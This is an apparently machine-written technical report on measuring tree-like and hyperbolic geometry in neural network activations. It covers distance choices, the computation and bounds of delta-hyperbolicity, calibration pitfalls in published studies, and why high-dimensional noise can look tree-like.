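# Measuring hyperbolic and curved geometry in neural network representations

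## What it means for activations to be curved or tree-like

A neural network transforms vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers, layer by layer. An activation, also called a hidden state, is the vector that the network computes at one layer for one input, or for one token (a word or a piece of a word) of a text. BERT-base, a language model that Google released in 2018, computes 768 numbers per token at each of its twelve layers, so a sentence of ten tokens becomes ten points in a 768-dimensional space at each layer. A token embedding is the learned vector that represents a vocabulary item before any layer has processed it. The token embedding of "die" is the same in every sentence, but its activation depends on the context. Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, plotted BERT's activations for "die" across many Wikipedia sentences and found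 separate clusters for three of its meanings.

A taxonomy of animals is a tree, and so is the grammatical parse of a sentence. If a network has learned such hierarchies, the distances between its activations might resemble those in a tree or in hyperbolic space. Hyperbolic space is negatively curved, and its large-scale distances behave much like those of a tree. Researchers test for this structure with estimators such as delta-hyperbolicity, which measures how far the distances among four points depart from tree distances, and Ollivier-Ricci curvature, which compares the neighbourhoods of linked points. Both estimators are computed from distances, so researchers must first choose how to measure the distance between activations.

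### Choosing a distance

A set of vectors becomes a geometric object, called a metric space, only when a rule assigns a distance to every pair. The default rule is Euclidean distance, the length of the straight line between two points. Cosine distance, one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, depends only on their directions. Another rule uses a nearest-neighbour graph, which links every point to its k closest points and gives each link its Euclidean length. The distance between two points is then the length of the shortest path through the links. If the points lie along a bent curve, this path follows the bend, while a straight line would cut across it.

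Seven points evenly spaced on a circle of radius one, a crude model of the days of the week, show how much this matters. The values below were calculated for this report, with k = 2 for the graph.

| Distance | Adjacent days | Days three steps apart | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 0.87 | 1.95 | 2.2 |
| Cosine | 0.38 | 1.90 | 5.0 |
| Shortest path on the graph | 0.87 | 2.60 | 3.0 |

Monday is three times as far from Thursday as from Tuesday only in graph distance. The cosine distances violate the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. For vectors of length one, cosine distance is half the square of Euclidean distance, and squaring inflates long distances more than short ones.

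The graph is sensitive to the choice of k. If k is too small, the graph splits into disconnected pieces, and if it is too large, a link can short-circuit the curve by joining two stretches that happen to pass close to each other. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) used the smallest k that kept the graph connected, which was 10 for activations of twentieth-century years in the small language model GPT-2. Positions along the graph then followed the order of the years almost perfectly (a rank correlation above 0.99). They warn that short circuits cause enormous errors in the estimated distances, and that researchers often have to prune the graph by hand.

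*Hyperbolic Image Embeddings* (Khrulkov, Mirvakhabova and colleagues, 2019) argues that the operations at the end of a network imply a geometry. An image classifier that separates classes with flat boundaries implies Euclidean geometry, and a face-recognition system that compares images by cosine similarity implies spherical geometry. This is a reasonable but inconclusive argument for using Euclidean distance in most networks, because the next layer usually applies a linear map, which can stretch some directions and flatten others. Two activations that are far apart at one layer may therefore differ only in ways that later layers discard.

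### Flat, spherical and hyperbolic space

Flat, spherical and hyperbolic spaces are the only kinds that look the same at every point and in every direction. The angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees in flat space, more on a sphere, and less in hyperbolic space, because the sides of a hyperbolic triangle bow inwards and make it thin. The spaces also differ in how fast they grow with distance from a point. The two-dimensional formulas below follow the comparison in *Hyperbolic Geometry of Complex Networks* (Krioukov, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2010), with curvature set to 0, +1 and −1. The values in the last column were calculated for this report.

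| Space | Angle sum of a triangle | Length of a circle of radius r | Area of a disc of radius r | Circle length at r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 180° | 2πr | πr² | 18.8 |
| Spherical | above 180° | 2π sin r | 2π(1 − cos r) | 0.9 |
| Hyperbolic | below 180° | 2π sinh r | 2π(cosh r − 1) | 62.9 |

On the unit sphere, a circle of radius 3 has shrunk almost to a point on the far side. In the hyperbolic plane, a circle's circumference grows exponentially with its radius r, because it is proportional to sinh r, which is close to eʳ/2 once r is larger than about 2.

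For computation, most machine-learning work represents hyperbolic space by the Poincaré ball. Its points are ordinary vectors x of Euclidean length ‖x‖ below one, with the distance

d(x, y) = arcosh(1 + 2‖x − y‖² / ((1 − ‖x‖²)(1 − ‖y‖²))).

The denominator shrinks towards the edge of the ball, so distances there become very large. A point 0.9 of the way to the edge is at hyperbolic distance 2.9 from the centre, one 0.99 of the way is at 5.3, and one 0.999 of the way is at 7.6 (own calculation). The coordinates are the same kind of numbers that any network computes, and only the distance formula makes the space hyperbolic.

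### Why trees fit hyperbolic space

A tree in this context is a set of nodes joined by links without loops, where each link may have its own length. A tree metric is a set of distances that equal path lengths between points on such a tree. Take a binary tree whose number of nodes doubles at each level, so that level 10 has 1,024 nodes and level 20 about a million. Nickel and Kiela (2017), in *Poincaré Embeddings for Learning Hierarchical Representations*, who brought hyperbolic embeddings into wide use in machine learning, describe what happens when one draws such a tree with each level on its own circle around the root. In the flat plane, with circles one unit apart, the gap between neighbouring nodes is 0.06 at level 10 and about 0.0001 at level 20. In the hyperbolic plane of curvature −1, with circles ln 2 ≈ 0.69 apart, the circle length doubles along with the number of nodes and the gap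 stays near 3.1 from the third level on. (Both figures are own calculations, with nodes evenly spaced and the gap measured along the circle.)

The popular argument that a flat plane runs out of room has limited force for neural networks, because doubling the radius of a ball in 768 flat dimensions multiplies its volume by 2 to the power 768. But in any number of flat dimensions, straight-line distances cannot match the distances along a branching tree. A star tree with three outer nodes, each joined to the centre by a link of length one, is enough to show this. Any two outer nodes are two units apart along the tree. Coenen and colleagues give a short proof that straight-line distances cannot reproduce this. If the first and second outer nodes are two units apart and each is one unit from the centre, all three points must lie on one line, with the centre at the midpoint. The same holds for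 the first and third. The second and third must then occupy the same spot, although the tree puts them two units apart.

In flat space, the closest fit places the three arms 120 degrees apart. With arms of length 1, the outer points are then 1.73 apart instead of 2, or 87% of the correct distance. Longer arms give the same percentage, because all the distances scale together. In the hyperbolic plane, the percentage rises with arm length. With the same angles, it is 89% for arms of length 1, 97% for length 5 and 99% for length 10 (own calculation from the hyperbolic law of cosines). Relative to the length of the arms, the shortest path between two outer points passes closer to the centre as the arms grow, which makes it more like a path in a tree that runs through the parent.

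In *Representation Tradeoffs for Hyperbolic Embeddings*, De Sa, Gu and colleagues (2018) use this property to embed a tree, extending earlier work by Rik Sarkar. They put the root at the centre of the disc and its children on a circle around it. For each child in turn, they reflect the disc so that the child moves to the centre, space its own children around it, and reflect everything back. Longer links reduce distortion, the amount by which an embedding stretches or shrinks the original distances, and two dimensions are enough to make the distortion as small as one likes. But longer links also require more numerical precision, since a hyperbolic distance of d takes about d bits to store. For WordNet, a large dictionary arranged as a hierarchy of concepts, the two-dimensional embedding needed almost 500 bits per number, and using ten dimensions reduced that to 32.

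Flat space can still represent a tree exactly if distance is measured as squared Euclidean distance. Coenen and colleagues place the root at zero and reach each further node from its parent by a step of length one, perpendicular to all other steps. Two nodes m links apart are then separated by m perpendicular steps, so by Pythagoras their squared Euclidean distance is m. The unsquared distances, √m, do not form a tree metric.

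### Three claims in the word "curved"

A paper that describes activations as curved may mean that the pairwise distances between them resemble distances in a tree. The activations don't need to lie on a surface for this to be true.

"Curved" may also mean that the data lie on a surface with intrinsic curvature, which one can detect by measuring distances within the surface. On the Earth, for example, a triangle with one corner at the North Pole and the other two on the equator, a quarter of the way round from each other, has three right angles, and a surveyor could confirm this without leaving the ground. A sheet of paper rolled into a tube has no intrinsic curvature, because rolling it doesn't change distances along the paper.

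The third possibility is that a feature, such as the year or the day of the week, traces a curve through flat space. This is extrinsic curvature, the bending of a curve or surface inside the space around it. A circle has extrinsic curvature but no intrinsic curvature. Distances measured along a short arc are the same as those on a straight segment, and a one-dimensional curve can't contain a triangle whose angles don't add up to 180 degrees. The bend can be detected only by comparing the distance along the curve with the straight-line distance across it, as in the example of the seven days.

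A shape can have one of these properties without the others. A circle is bent but far from tree-like. De Sa and colleagues illustrate this by cutting a ring open to make a tree, which moves two neighbours from one step apart to five. A sphere has intrinsic curvature, but it is positive, which is the wrong sign for trees. Even negative curvature makes distances tree-like only at a large enough scale, which is why the arms of length 1 above did barely better than flat space. Evidence for one claim is therefore not evidence for the others, though papers often switch between them.

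### Points in a flat space

Activations are vectors of real numbers, and with the ordinary Euclidean distance the space that holds them is flat, whatever the network has learned. Flat space of two or more dimensions, taken as a whole, is not delta-hyperbolic for any finite delta, as *Hyperbolic Entailment Cones for Learning Hierarchical Embeddings* (2018) notes, while the Poincaré ball is. An estimator instead tests how a finite set of points is arranged under a chosen distance.

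Such a set can have tree distances inside a flat space. Points on a straight line do. So do equidistant points, however many there are, because they match the outer nodes of a star tree with equal arms whose centre is missing from the data. The impossibility proof above doesn't apply to them because it relies on the centre being one of the points. The set can also have negative intrinsic curvature. Krioukov and colleagues state that no Euclidean space can contain hyperbolic space isometrically, that is, with all distances intact. This is correct for straight-line distances. But John Nash's embedding theorem shows that a surface in a flat space of enough dimensions can have hyperbolic distances when one measures along the surface.

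The outcome also depends on which points are in the set. *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses all tokens of a single prompt at a single layer, so it measures relations among the words of one text. Khrulkov and colleagues use samples of 1,000 images from a data set, with one vector per image. Other studies use the token embeddings of a vocabulary. These sets could reflect different trees, such as a parse tree for the prompt, a hierarchy of categories for the images and a taxonomy of word meanings for the vocabulary, so a result for one set is weak evidence about the others. *Hyperbolic Large Language Models* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, overlooks this dependence when it cites low delta values for token embeddings as "compelling empirical evidence" that hyperbolic geometry fits the intrinsic structure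 of language model representations. Those values describe distances within one set of input vectors, and a small delta does not identify which tree, if any, produced it.

These distinctions matter to interpretability researchers because many of their methods assume a way of measuring distance. Some use probes, small models trained to read information out of activations. John Hewitt and Christopher Manning's structural probe for BERT finds a single linear map after which squared distances between words approximate their distances in the parse tree (reviewed in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, 2024). *Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces* (2021) replaced the Euclidean probe with a hyperbolic one and concluded that the Euclidean version may underestimate the syntactic information present. Both probes are trained to fit distances to a known tree, so their success shows that the tree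 can be recovered, but not that the raw activations are tree-like. The choice of distance also affects clustering, because it can change which points are neighbours. Steering, which changes a model's behaviour by shifting its activations, usually moves them along a straight line. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports that this can push activations off a curved set and distort the model's predictions. In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) found that the ratio of distance along the data to straight-line distance varies considerably between concepts. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared distances between Llama 3.1 8B's activations for months of the year with distances between its output distributions. The correlation was 0.89 when they measured along a fitted curve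 and 0.53 along straight lines. Some methods are also designed around claims about hierarchy. *Hesitation Has a Geometry* (2026) trains a probe that maps the activations of ordinary language models into the Poincaré ball and takes its steering directions from there, on the grounds that language and multi-step reasoning are largely hierarchical.

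## Delta-hyperbolicity: definition, computation and range

Mikhail Gromov introduced delta-hyperbolicity in 1987 to study infinite groups, where it is enough to know whether delta is finite. Delta is always finite for a finite set of activations, so researchers have to interpret its size. To do that, they need to know how delta was computed and scaled, and which values the chosen distance allows.

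### Three sums over four points

There are three ways to divide four points x, y, z and w into two pairs, and each gives a sum of two distances:

d(x, y) + d(z, w),  d(x, z) + d(y, w),  d(x, w) + d(y, z).

A set of four points, or quartet, can be split into two pairs in three ways, and each split gives a sum of the two distances within the pairs. Let S ≤ M ≤ L be these sums. The delta of the quartet is half the gap between the two largest sums, δ = (L − M)/2. The delta of a data set is the maximum over all its quartets. Relative delta, δ_rel, is 2δ divided by the diameter, the largest distance in the set, so multiplying all distances by a constant doesn't change it.

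For example, a tree might have two inner nodes joined by a link of length 2. Leaves A and B are attached to one inner node by links of length 1 and 2, and leaves C and D are attached to the other by links of length 1 and 3. The paths from A to C and from B to D have lengths 4 and 7, which sum to 11. The paths from A to D and from B to C have lengths 6 and 5, which also sum to 11. These sums agree because both pairings cross the middle link twice. The third pairing, A with B and C with D, doesn't cross it, and its sum is 3 + 4 = 7. In a square with sides of length 1, each pair of opposite sides sums to 2 and the diagonals sum to 2√2, so the two largest sums differ.

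| Quartet | S | M | L | δ | Diameter | δ_rel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 7 | 11 | 11 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Unit square | 2 | 2 | 2.828 | 0.414 | 1.414 | 0.586 |

The two largest sums are equal for every quartet in every tree. Conversely, if L = M for every quartet in a finite set, then some weighted tree reproduces all of the set's distances exactly. Gómez and Mémoli (2023), in *The Four Point Condition*, trace this result to a 1965 proof by Zaretskii for whole-number distances and to later proofs for the general case. The smallest sum, S, does not affect δ. In a tree it only determines the length of the middle link, which is (M − S)/2, or 2 in the example. When all three sums are equal, the middle link has length zero and the quartet is a star tree.

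### The Gromov product

Gromov's own definition starts from a base point w. The Gromov product of x and y is

(x|y)_w = ½ (d(x, w) + d(y, w) − d(x, y)).

In a tree, this is the length that the path from w to x shares with the path from w to y before they separate. In the example with A as the base point, the paths to C and D share a length of 3, and the path to B shares only 1 with either of them. A set is δ-hyperbolic if, for all choices of the four points,

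(x|z)_w ≥ min{(x|y)_w, (y|z)_w} − δ.

This condition gives the same value as the three pair sums. Let T be the total distance from w to the other three points, d(x, w) + d(y, w) + d(z, w). Then (x|y)_w = (T − [d(x, y) + d(z, w)])/2, and the other two products have the same form with the other two pair sums. The smallest product therefore corresponds to L and the middle product to M. Their difference is (L − M)/2, which is the slack that the inequality needs for this quartet. *Hyperbolicity, slimness, and minsize, on average* (Gilbert and Yim, 2024) uses the same formula for the four-point value. Any of the four points can serve as the base, because the pair sums do not depend on that choice.

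### Computing delta for a data set

Khrulkov and colleagues brought an efficient algorithm for δ to image features. It runs as follows.

1. Draw 1,000 points from the data set and compute all pairwise distances.
2. Choose one point w₀ as the base and fill a matrix G with the Gromov products of all pairs.
3. Compute the max-min product of G with itself. Its entry for points i and j is the maximum over k of min(G_ik, G_kj).
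4. Subtract G from the result. The largest remaining entry is δ.
5. Divide 2δ by the diameter of the sample, and average over repeated samples (ten for the image features).

For the unit square with corner A as the base point, the Gromov product of A's two neighbours, B and D, is 0.293, and the product of the opposite corner C with either of them is 0.707. The max-min entry for B and D is therefore 0.707, reached through C, and subtracting 0.293 gives the correct value of 0.414.

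The δ computed for a data set can depend on the base point w₀, because the algorithm examines only the quartets that contain w₀. In a sample of 1,000 points, these are 166 million of about 41 billion quartets, or 0.4%. Khrulkov and colleagues justify using a single base point by claiming that δ does not depend on it, which is true for one quartet but not for a data set. Chatterjee and Sloman (2019), in *Average Gromov Hyperbolicity and the Parisi Ansatz*, state that if the inequality holds with some δ at one base point, it holds with 2δ at every base point.

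A unit square plus its centre shows that the full factor of two can occur (own calculation). For the centre and any three corners, the two largest sums are 2.121 and 1.707, so δ is 0.207. With the centre as w₀, the algorithm never evaluates the four corners together and returns 0.207, while the true value is 0.414. With a corner as w₀, it returns 0.414. A result from one base point therefore only shows that the sample's δ lies between that result and twice that result. Researchers can narrow the range by repeating the calculation with other base points and keeping the largest value.

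Exact computation avoids the problem but is slow, because checking every quartet of n points takes a number of steps proportional to n⁴. *Bridging Arbitrary and Tree Metrics via Differentiable Gromov Hyperbolicity* (Houedry, Martin-Baillon and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best known algorithm in theory needs about n^3.69 steps, which is still impractical for large sets. For graphs, faster exact methods skip most quartets, because certain pairs of far-apart nodes are enough to find the maximum.

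Many researchers sample instead, but sampling can miss the quartets that determine δ. Houedry and colleagues describe a large tree with four extra points attached far from the rest. Those four points determine δ, but a small random subset is unlikely to contain them. A random sample of 1,000 points from 50,000 has about a one in six million chance of including all four (own calculation). The risk is smaller when the data are dense. Moving each of four points by at most ε changes their δ by at most 4ε, so a sample that contains a near neighbour of each of the four determining points gives almost the same value.

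The maximum also tends to rise with sample size, which makes results from samples of different sizes hard to compare. The mean over quartets does not have this problem, and one can estimate it from randomly drawn quartets. Țifrea, Bécigneul and Ganea preferred the mean in their study of word embeddings, *Poincaré GloVe* (2018), partly because adding or removing one point can change the maximum but hardly affects the mean. They also point out that the maximum can rule out a useful space. The product of two hyperbolic planes contains a flat plane, so its maximum δ is infinite, although each factor can still hold a tree. However, the mean gives less information about the shape of the whole set, as the results on averages below show.

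Houedry and colleagues also define a smoothed δ, which gradient descent can lower when adjusting a set of distances to resemble a tree. They replace each maximum and minimum with a logarithm of a sum of exponentials, with a parameter λ that controls the sharpness. The smoothed value lies between δ − (ln 2)/λ and δ + (4 ln n)/λ. For 1,000 points with diameter 1 and λ = 100, the upper margin is 0.28 (own calculation), almost as large as the highest δ that Euclidean distances allow. A margin of 0.01 would need λ of about 2,800. To reduce computation, they calculate the smoothed value on many small batches and combine the results. They prove that this comes close to the true δ when all distances are independent random numbers. Distances between activations are not independent, so the proof does not cover them. The evidence for using the method on activations is their finding that it worked well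 on a variety of graphs. The smoothed δ is good for fitting trees but a poor choice for reporting a measurement unless λ is stated and large.

Published figures also differ in how they scale δ. The unit square gives five different numbers (the last one is an own calculation).

| Quantity | Value for the unit square |
|---|---|
| Gap between the two largest sums, L − M | 0.828 |
| δ | 0.414 |
| δ / diameter | 0.293 |
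| δ_rel = 2δ / diameter | 0.586 |
| 2 × mean δ / mean distance (Țifrea and colleagues) | 0.728 |

### The ceiling for Euclidean distances

Relative delta can never exceed 1, whatever the distance, as long as it obeys the triangle inequality. Quraishi (2026), in *Characterizing Hyperbolicity in Graphs*, gives a short proof. Treat the four points as the corners of a quadrilateral whose diagonals p and q form the largest sum, L = p + q. Let a and a′ be one pair of opposite sides and b and b′ the other. Each diagonal is at most as long as a detour along two sides, which gives four inequalities:

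p ≤ a + b,  p ≤ a′ + b′,  q ≤ a + b′,  q ≤ a′ + b.

Adding the triangle inequalities gives 2L ≤ 2(M + S) ≤ 4M, so M is at least L/2 and δ = (L − M)/2 is at most L/4. Neither diagonal exceeds the diameter, so L is at most twice the diameter. Therefore δ is at most half the diameter, and δ_rel is at most 1.

Straight-line distances cannot get that far. They obey Ptolemy's inequality, pq ≤ aa′ + bb′, which Gómez and Mémoli note holds for four points in flat space of any dimension. The product of two numbers is at most a quarter of their squared sum, so aa′ and bb′ are each at most M²/4. It follows that pq ≤ M²/2, or M ≥ √(2pq). If the diagonals are equal, then M ≥ √2 p, and

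δ ≤ (2p − √2 p)/2 = (1 − 1/√2) p ≈ 0.293 p.

If the diagonals are unequal, the proof also needs the triangle inequality (own derivation). Let the longer diagonal have length 1 and the shorter one length t. Ptolemy's inequality gives L − M ≤ 1 + t − √(2t). The right side is convex in t and equals 2 − √2 ≈ 0.586 at both t = 3 − 2√2 ≈ 0.172 and t = 1, so it is at most 0.586 between them. For t below 0.172, the relation M ≥ L/2 from the previous proof gives L − M ≤ (1 + t)/2, which is also at most 0.586. So δ is at most 0.293 times the diameter and δ_rel is at most 0.586, and the square attains both bounds.

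Quraishi proves that the same upper bound holds for quartets in the hyperbolic plane; earlier work had found this value only numerically. Very small quartets come arbitrarily close to the bound because the plane is almost flat at small scales.

### Calibration on known spaces

Khrulkov and colleagues checked their algorithm on samples from four spaces for which they knew the theoretical value.

| Space | Theoretical δ_rel | Measured δ_rel |
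|---|---|---|
| Tree | 0 | 0.0 |
| Poincaré disc | 0 | 0.18 ± 0.08 |
| Upper half of a sphere | 1 | 0.86 ± 0.11 |
| Sphere | 1 | 0.97 ± 0.13 |

On a sphere, δ_rel can reach 1 if distance is measured along the surface. Four points spaced evenly around the equator of a unit sphere are π/2 from their neighbours and π from the opposite point. The three sums in the four-point condition are therefore π, π and 2π, which gives δ = π/2 and δ_rel = 1. With straight-line distances, the same points give δ_rel = 0.586. Khrulkov and colleagues measured 0.97, which is impossible with straight-line distances, so they presumably used distances along the surface.

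For image features, however, they used Euclidean distance. They judged the results, which lay between 0.17 and 0.26, to be strongly hyperbolic because they were much closer to 0 than to 1, the value they took to mean a complete absence of hyperbolicity. That comparison is wrong for feature vectors because no set of vectors under Euclidean distance can score above 0.586, so every set is closer to 0 than to 1 unless it scores between 0.5 and 0.586. Using a single base point can also halve the score, so even a set at the Euclidean maximum might score 0.293. Including a flat plane in the calibration would have exposed the problem. Scores near 0 can also mislead, because random high-dimensional points are nearly equidistant and score close to 0 without any hierarchy.

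The disc scores 0.18 instead of the theoretical 0 because any sample of it has a finite diameter, while the whole disc has an infinite one. A set in the hyperbolic plane with a diameter of 7.7 can have a δ_rel of up to 0.18 (own calculation from a formula given below).

Khrulkov and colleagues used δ_rel to choose the curvature of a hyperbolic layer. They restricted the Poincaré ball to points of length at most 1 − 10⁻⁵, took its diameter as 12.204, and obtained a reference δ_rel of 0.144. But 12.2 is the distance from the centre to the edge, so the diameter is 24.4. They also took δ for the ball to be ln(1 + √2) ≈ 0.88, which is the constant for a definition based on triangles. Quraishi gives ln 2 ≈ 0.69 as the four-point constant of the hyperbolic plane. With both corrections, the reference value falls to 0.057. Their rule divides the reference value by the measured δ_rel and squares the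 result to get the curvature parameter, so their typical estimate of 0.33 would become about 0.05 (own calculation). They report that 0.33 worked well but that adjusting it, for example to 0.05, sometimes worked better, though the match with the corrected estimate may be a coincidence.

### How delta grows with scale

Every bounded set, including every finite one, is δ-hyperbolic for some δ. Gómez and Mémoli give the example of the unit sphere, which is positively curved but satisfies the four-point condition with δ = π. A single value of δ therefore cannot separate hyperbolic from non-hyperbolic data. For infinite spaces, the distinction is whether δ levels off or keeps growing as one includes more distant points.

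Quraishi turns this into a curve for finite sets. For each value x, one finds the largest δ among the quartets whose own diameter is x. In the hyperbolic plane of curvature −1, the curve is

Γ(x) = x − arcosh(cosh²(x/2)),

which approaches ln 2 as x grows. In the flat plane it is the straight line 0.293x, and in a tree it is zero throughout. The table compares the two planes (own calculation from these formulas).

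| Diameter of quartet | Largest δ, flat | Largest δ, hyperbolic | δ_rel, flat | δ_rel, hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 1.46 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 2.93 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 5.86 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.07 |

At a diameter of 1, the planes would be hard to distinguish even with perfect data, whereas at 10 their δ values differ by a factor of four. Raw δ is misleading because it can depend on size as well as geometry. A square grid of nodes with links between neighbours and n links along each side has δ = n, so a bigger grid looks less hyperbolic although its geometry is the same. Quraishi proposes a score that adds up the curve's values at all whole-number diameters and divides by the largest total possible in any metric space. Trees score 0, and the grid scores 2n/(2n + 1), which is close to 1 for all but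 the smallest grids. For activations under Euclidean distance, the maximum score would again be about 0.59.

*Hyperbolic Neural Population Geometry Benefits Computation* (Wu, Hung and colleagues, 2026) presents a theory of neural population codes, which describe how groups of neurons represent a stimulus. The theory uses growth as its criterion for hyperbolic geometry. It models place cells, hippocampal neurons that fire when an animal is near a particular location. Each model cell responds most strongly at one location, and its response falls off as a bell curve around it. The widths of these curves follow an exponential distribution, so most cells cover a small area and a few cover a large one. The distance between two locations is minus the logarithm of the overlap between the activity patterns they evoke, plus a constant.

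Wu and colleagues then let the side length of the environment grow. They prove that, with enough neurons, randomly chosen quartets of locations satisfy the four-point condition with high probability, for a δ that becomes negligible relative to the side length. They present simulations as confirmation of the theorem. Varying the size is a better test than measuring δ in one environment, because in a flat geometry δ would grow in proportion to size. However, the theorem does not bound δ_rel, because it covers most quartets but not the worst ones, and it compares δ with the physical size of the environment instead of the largest distance between activity patterns. Their distance can also violate the triangle inequality. In their discussion, they describe the geometry as 0-hyperbolic, or exactly a tree, which is a stronger claim than the theorem.

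The same approach could work for activations by grouping quartets by diameter, but only if the data contain a wide range of distances. In high dimensions, nearly all distances are often similar, so the quartets would cover only a small part of the curve.

### Changing the distance changes delta

Transforming the distances can change δ without changing which points are nearest to which. The table applies several distance rules to the corners of a square (own calculation). The first two rows use the circle through the corners, with the cosine measured from its centre.

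| Distance between corners | δ_rel |
|---|---|
| Arc length along the circle | 1 |
| Cosine distance | 1 |
| Euclidean distance d | 0.586 |
| √d, side length 1 | 0.318 |
| ln(1 + d), side length 1 | 0.427 |
| ln(1 + d), side length 100 | 0.139 |

With ln(1 + d), the result even depends on the unit of measurement, as the last two rows show.

Replacing d by ln(1 + d) makes any metric space hyperbolic, including the flat plane, with δ at most ln 2. The proof uses the quadrilateral from before (own derivation). Let a be the longest side. If a′ is at least as long as b or b′, the triangle inequality makes one diagonal at most 2a′ and the other at most 2a, so (1 + p)(1 + q) is at most 4(1 + a)(1 + a′). If a′ is shorter than both, the diagonals are at most 2b and 2b′, so the product is at most 4(1 + b)(1 + b′). After taking logarithms, the largest sum exceeds the middle one by at most ln 4, and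 half of that is ln 2. The hyperbolic plane has the same constant, but here it comes entirely from the logarithm. A low δ under a logarithmic distance is therefore evidence about the data only if δ is also low without the logarithm.

GloVe learns word vectors from counts of how often pairs of words occur near each other. Țifrea and colleagues converted such counts from Wikipedia into distances in eight ways, each time applying the inverse of a different increasing function h to the same measure of dissimilarity, so every conversion keeps the word pairs in the same order from most to least similar.

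| Function h(x) | Mean distance | 2 × mean δ / mean distance |
|---|---|---|
| log x | 18,950 | 0.897 |
| x | 18.95 | 0.081 |
| x² | 4.35 | 0.041 |
| cosh² x | 2.36 | 0.014 |
| cosh¹⁰ x | 1.49 | 0.0034 |

The ratio falls by a factor of more than 260 from the first row to the last, although the counts never change. The functions in the lower rows compress large distances, which makes the distances more equal and the quartets more like star trees. Țifrea and colleagues took the low values as a reason to embed words in hyperbolic space. The table supports that choice only if there is already a reason to prefer one of the functions that give low values.

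### What a small delta guarantees

If δ is small but not zero, the distances should be close to those of some tree. Chatterjee and Sloman quote an explicit guarantee from Ghys and de la Harpe for the maximum δ. For up to 2ᵏ + 2 points, some tree has distances that never exceed the original ones and fall short by at most 2kδ. This holds even when the maximum is computed from a single base point. For 1,000 points, k is 10 and the error can reach 20δ. A data set with diameter 1 and δ_rel = 0.1 has δ = 0.05, so the bound equals the diameter and is uninformative. Guaranteeing an error of at most a tenth of the diameter would require a δ_rel of 0.01 or less (own calculation). A tree may fit far better than this worst case, but checking this requires fitting one. In general, the bound has to grow with the logarithm of the number of points.

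Chatterjee and Sloman avoid this dependence on the number of points by using an average. They fix a base point, draw three points at random, and average the amount by which the Gromov-product inequality fails when its δ is set to zero. If this average is small enough, there is a tree whose Gromov products are close to the original ones for typical pairs of points, and the converse also holds. The result applies to sets of any size, including infinite ones, but it gives no practical threshold for "small enough". The proof relies on Szemerédi's regularity lemma, a theorem about large graphs that gives extremely poor numerical bounds, and Chatterjee and Sloman say that one cannot expect useful rates from it. A mean δ of 0.01 therefore can't be converted into an error for the best tree.

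Averaging also weakens the link between δ and slim triangles. A triangle is slim if every point on each side lies close to one of the other two sides. In a space where shortest paths connect all points, worst-case bounds on δ and on slimness are equivalent up to a constant factor. If the four-point condition holds with δ, every triangle is slim to within 3δ, and if every triangle is slim to within δ, the four-point condition holds with 2δ. Gilbert and Yim show that the mean δ is small if triangles are slim on average, but that a small mean δ does not guarantee that typical triangles are slim.

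One example is a random regular graph, in which every node has the same number of links, at least three, to randomly chosen nodes. The average slimness of its triangles and the maximum δ both grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of nodes, while the mean δ grows more slowly than any function that tends to infinity. This is probably because most pairs of nodes in such a graph are about equally far apart, so a typical quartet resembles a star tree. Some other definitions stay equivalent on average. Slimness stays within a factor of four of thinness, a stricter condition that compares points at equal distances from a corner of the triangle, and two measures of a triangle's inner size, minsize and insize, stay within a factor of three of each other.

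Four equidistant points in flat space have a δ of exactly zero, because the six distances between them fit a tree perfectly. But the flat space between them is not tree-like. The straight-line triangles connecting the points are equilateral, and the midpoint of each side is 0.43 side lengths away from the other two sides (own calculation).

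## Why high-dimensional noise looks tree-like

Points with no hierarchy can have a δ close to zero. Gilbert and Yim show this with points drawn from a Gaussian (normal) distribution in flat space, scaled so that the typical distance between two points stays near √2 as the number of dimensions grows. All the distances then approach √2, and the average δ approaches 0. The triangles between the points become equilateral rather than slim, and their thinness, minsize and insize all approach √2/2 ≈ 0.71. (Gilbert and Yim give the same limit for slimness, but the value for an equilateral triangle of this size is 0.61, by own calculation.) They warn that a researcher who sees a small δ could wrongly conclude that such a sample came from a hyperbolic space.

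High-dimensional noise looks tree-like because of distance concentration: distances between random points tend to become nearly equal in high dimensions. A squared distance is a sum of squared differences, one per coordinate, and this sum varies less relative to its size as the number of coordinates grows. *The Remarkable Simplicity of Very High Dimensional Data* (Murtagh, 2008) quotes a theorem by Hall, Marron and Neeman that if the number of points stays fixed while the dimension grows, the points in the limit form a regular simplex, a shape whose corners are all equally far apart.

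Such a set fits a star tree, so its δ is zero, but a star tree has no groups or levels. In a hierarchy, some points are closer to each other than to the rest, so in some quartets the smallest pair sum S is clearly below the other two. Since δ does not depend on S, it is zero for both the star tree and the hierarchy.

In their proof for random regular graphs, Gilbert and Yim bound the mean δ by twice the standard deviation of the distances, and they remark that the proof barely uses the structure of quartets. (By my calculation, allowing for quartets whose two smaller sums are equal raises the factor to about 2.1, which does not affect the argument.) Therefore, if the distances in any data set vary little relative to their mean, the mean δ is small relative to the mean distance, whatever the geometry.

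### How small delta gets for Gaussian points

The size of the effect follows from a leading-order calculation, made for this report, which keeps only the largest random terms. Take independent points in d dimensions whose coordinates are all standard normal. The squared distance between points i and j is

‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² = ‖xᵢ‖² + ‖xⱼ‖² − 2 xᵢ·xⱼ.

For large d, the squared length ‖xᵢ‖² is close to d + √(2d) aᵢ, and the dot product xᵢ·xⱼ is close to √d gᵢⱼ, where all the a's and g's behave like independent standard normal numbers. Taking the square root gives

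d(xᵢ, xⱼ) ≈ √(2d) + (aᵢ + aⱼ)/2 − gᵢⱼ/√2.

The random terms have variances of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, so the standard deviation of a distance is about 1 in any high dimension d, while the typical distance, √(2d), grows with d.

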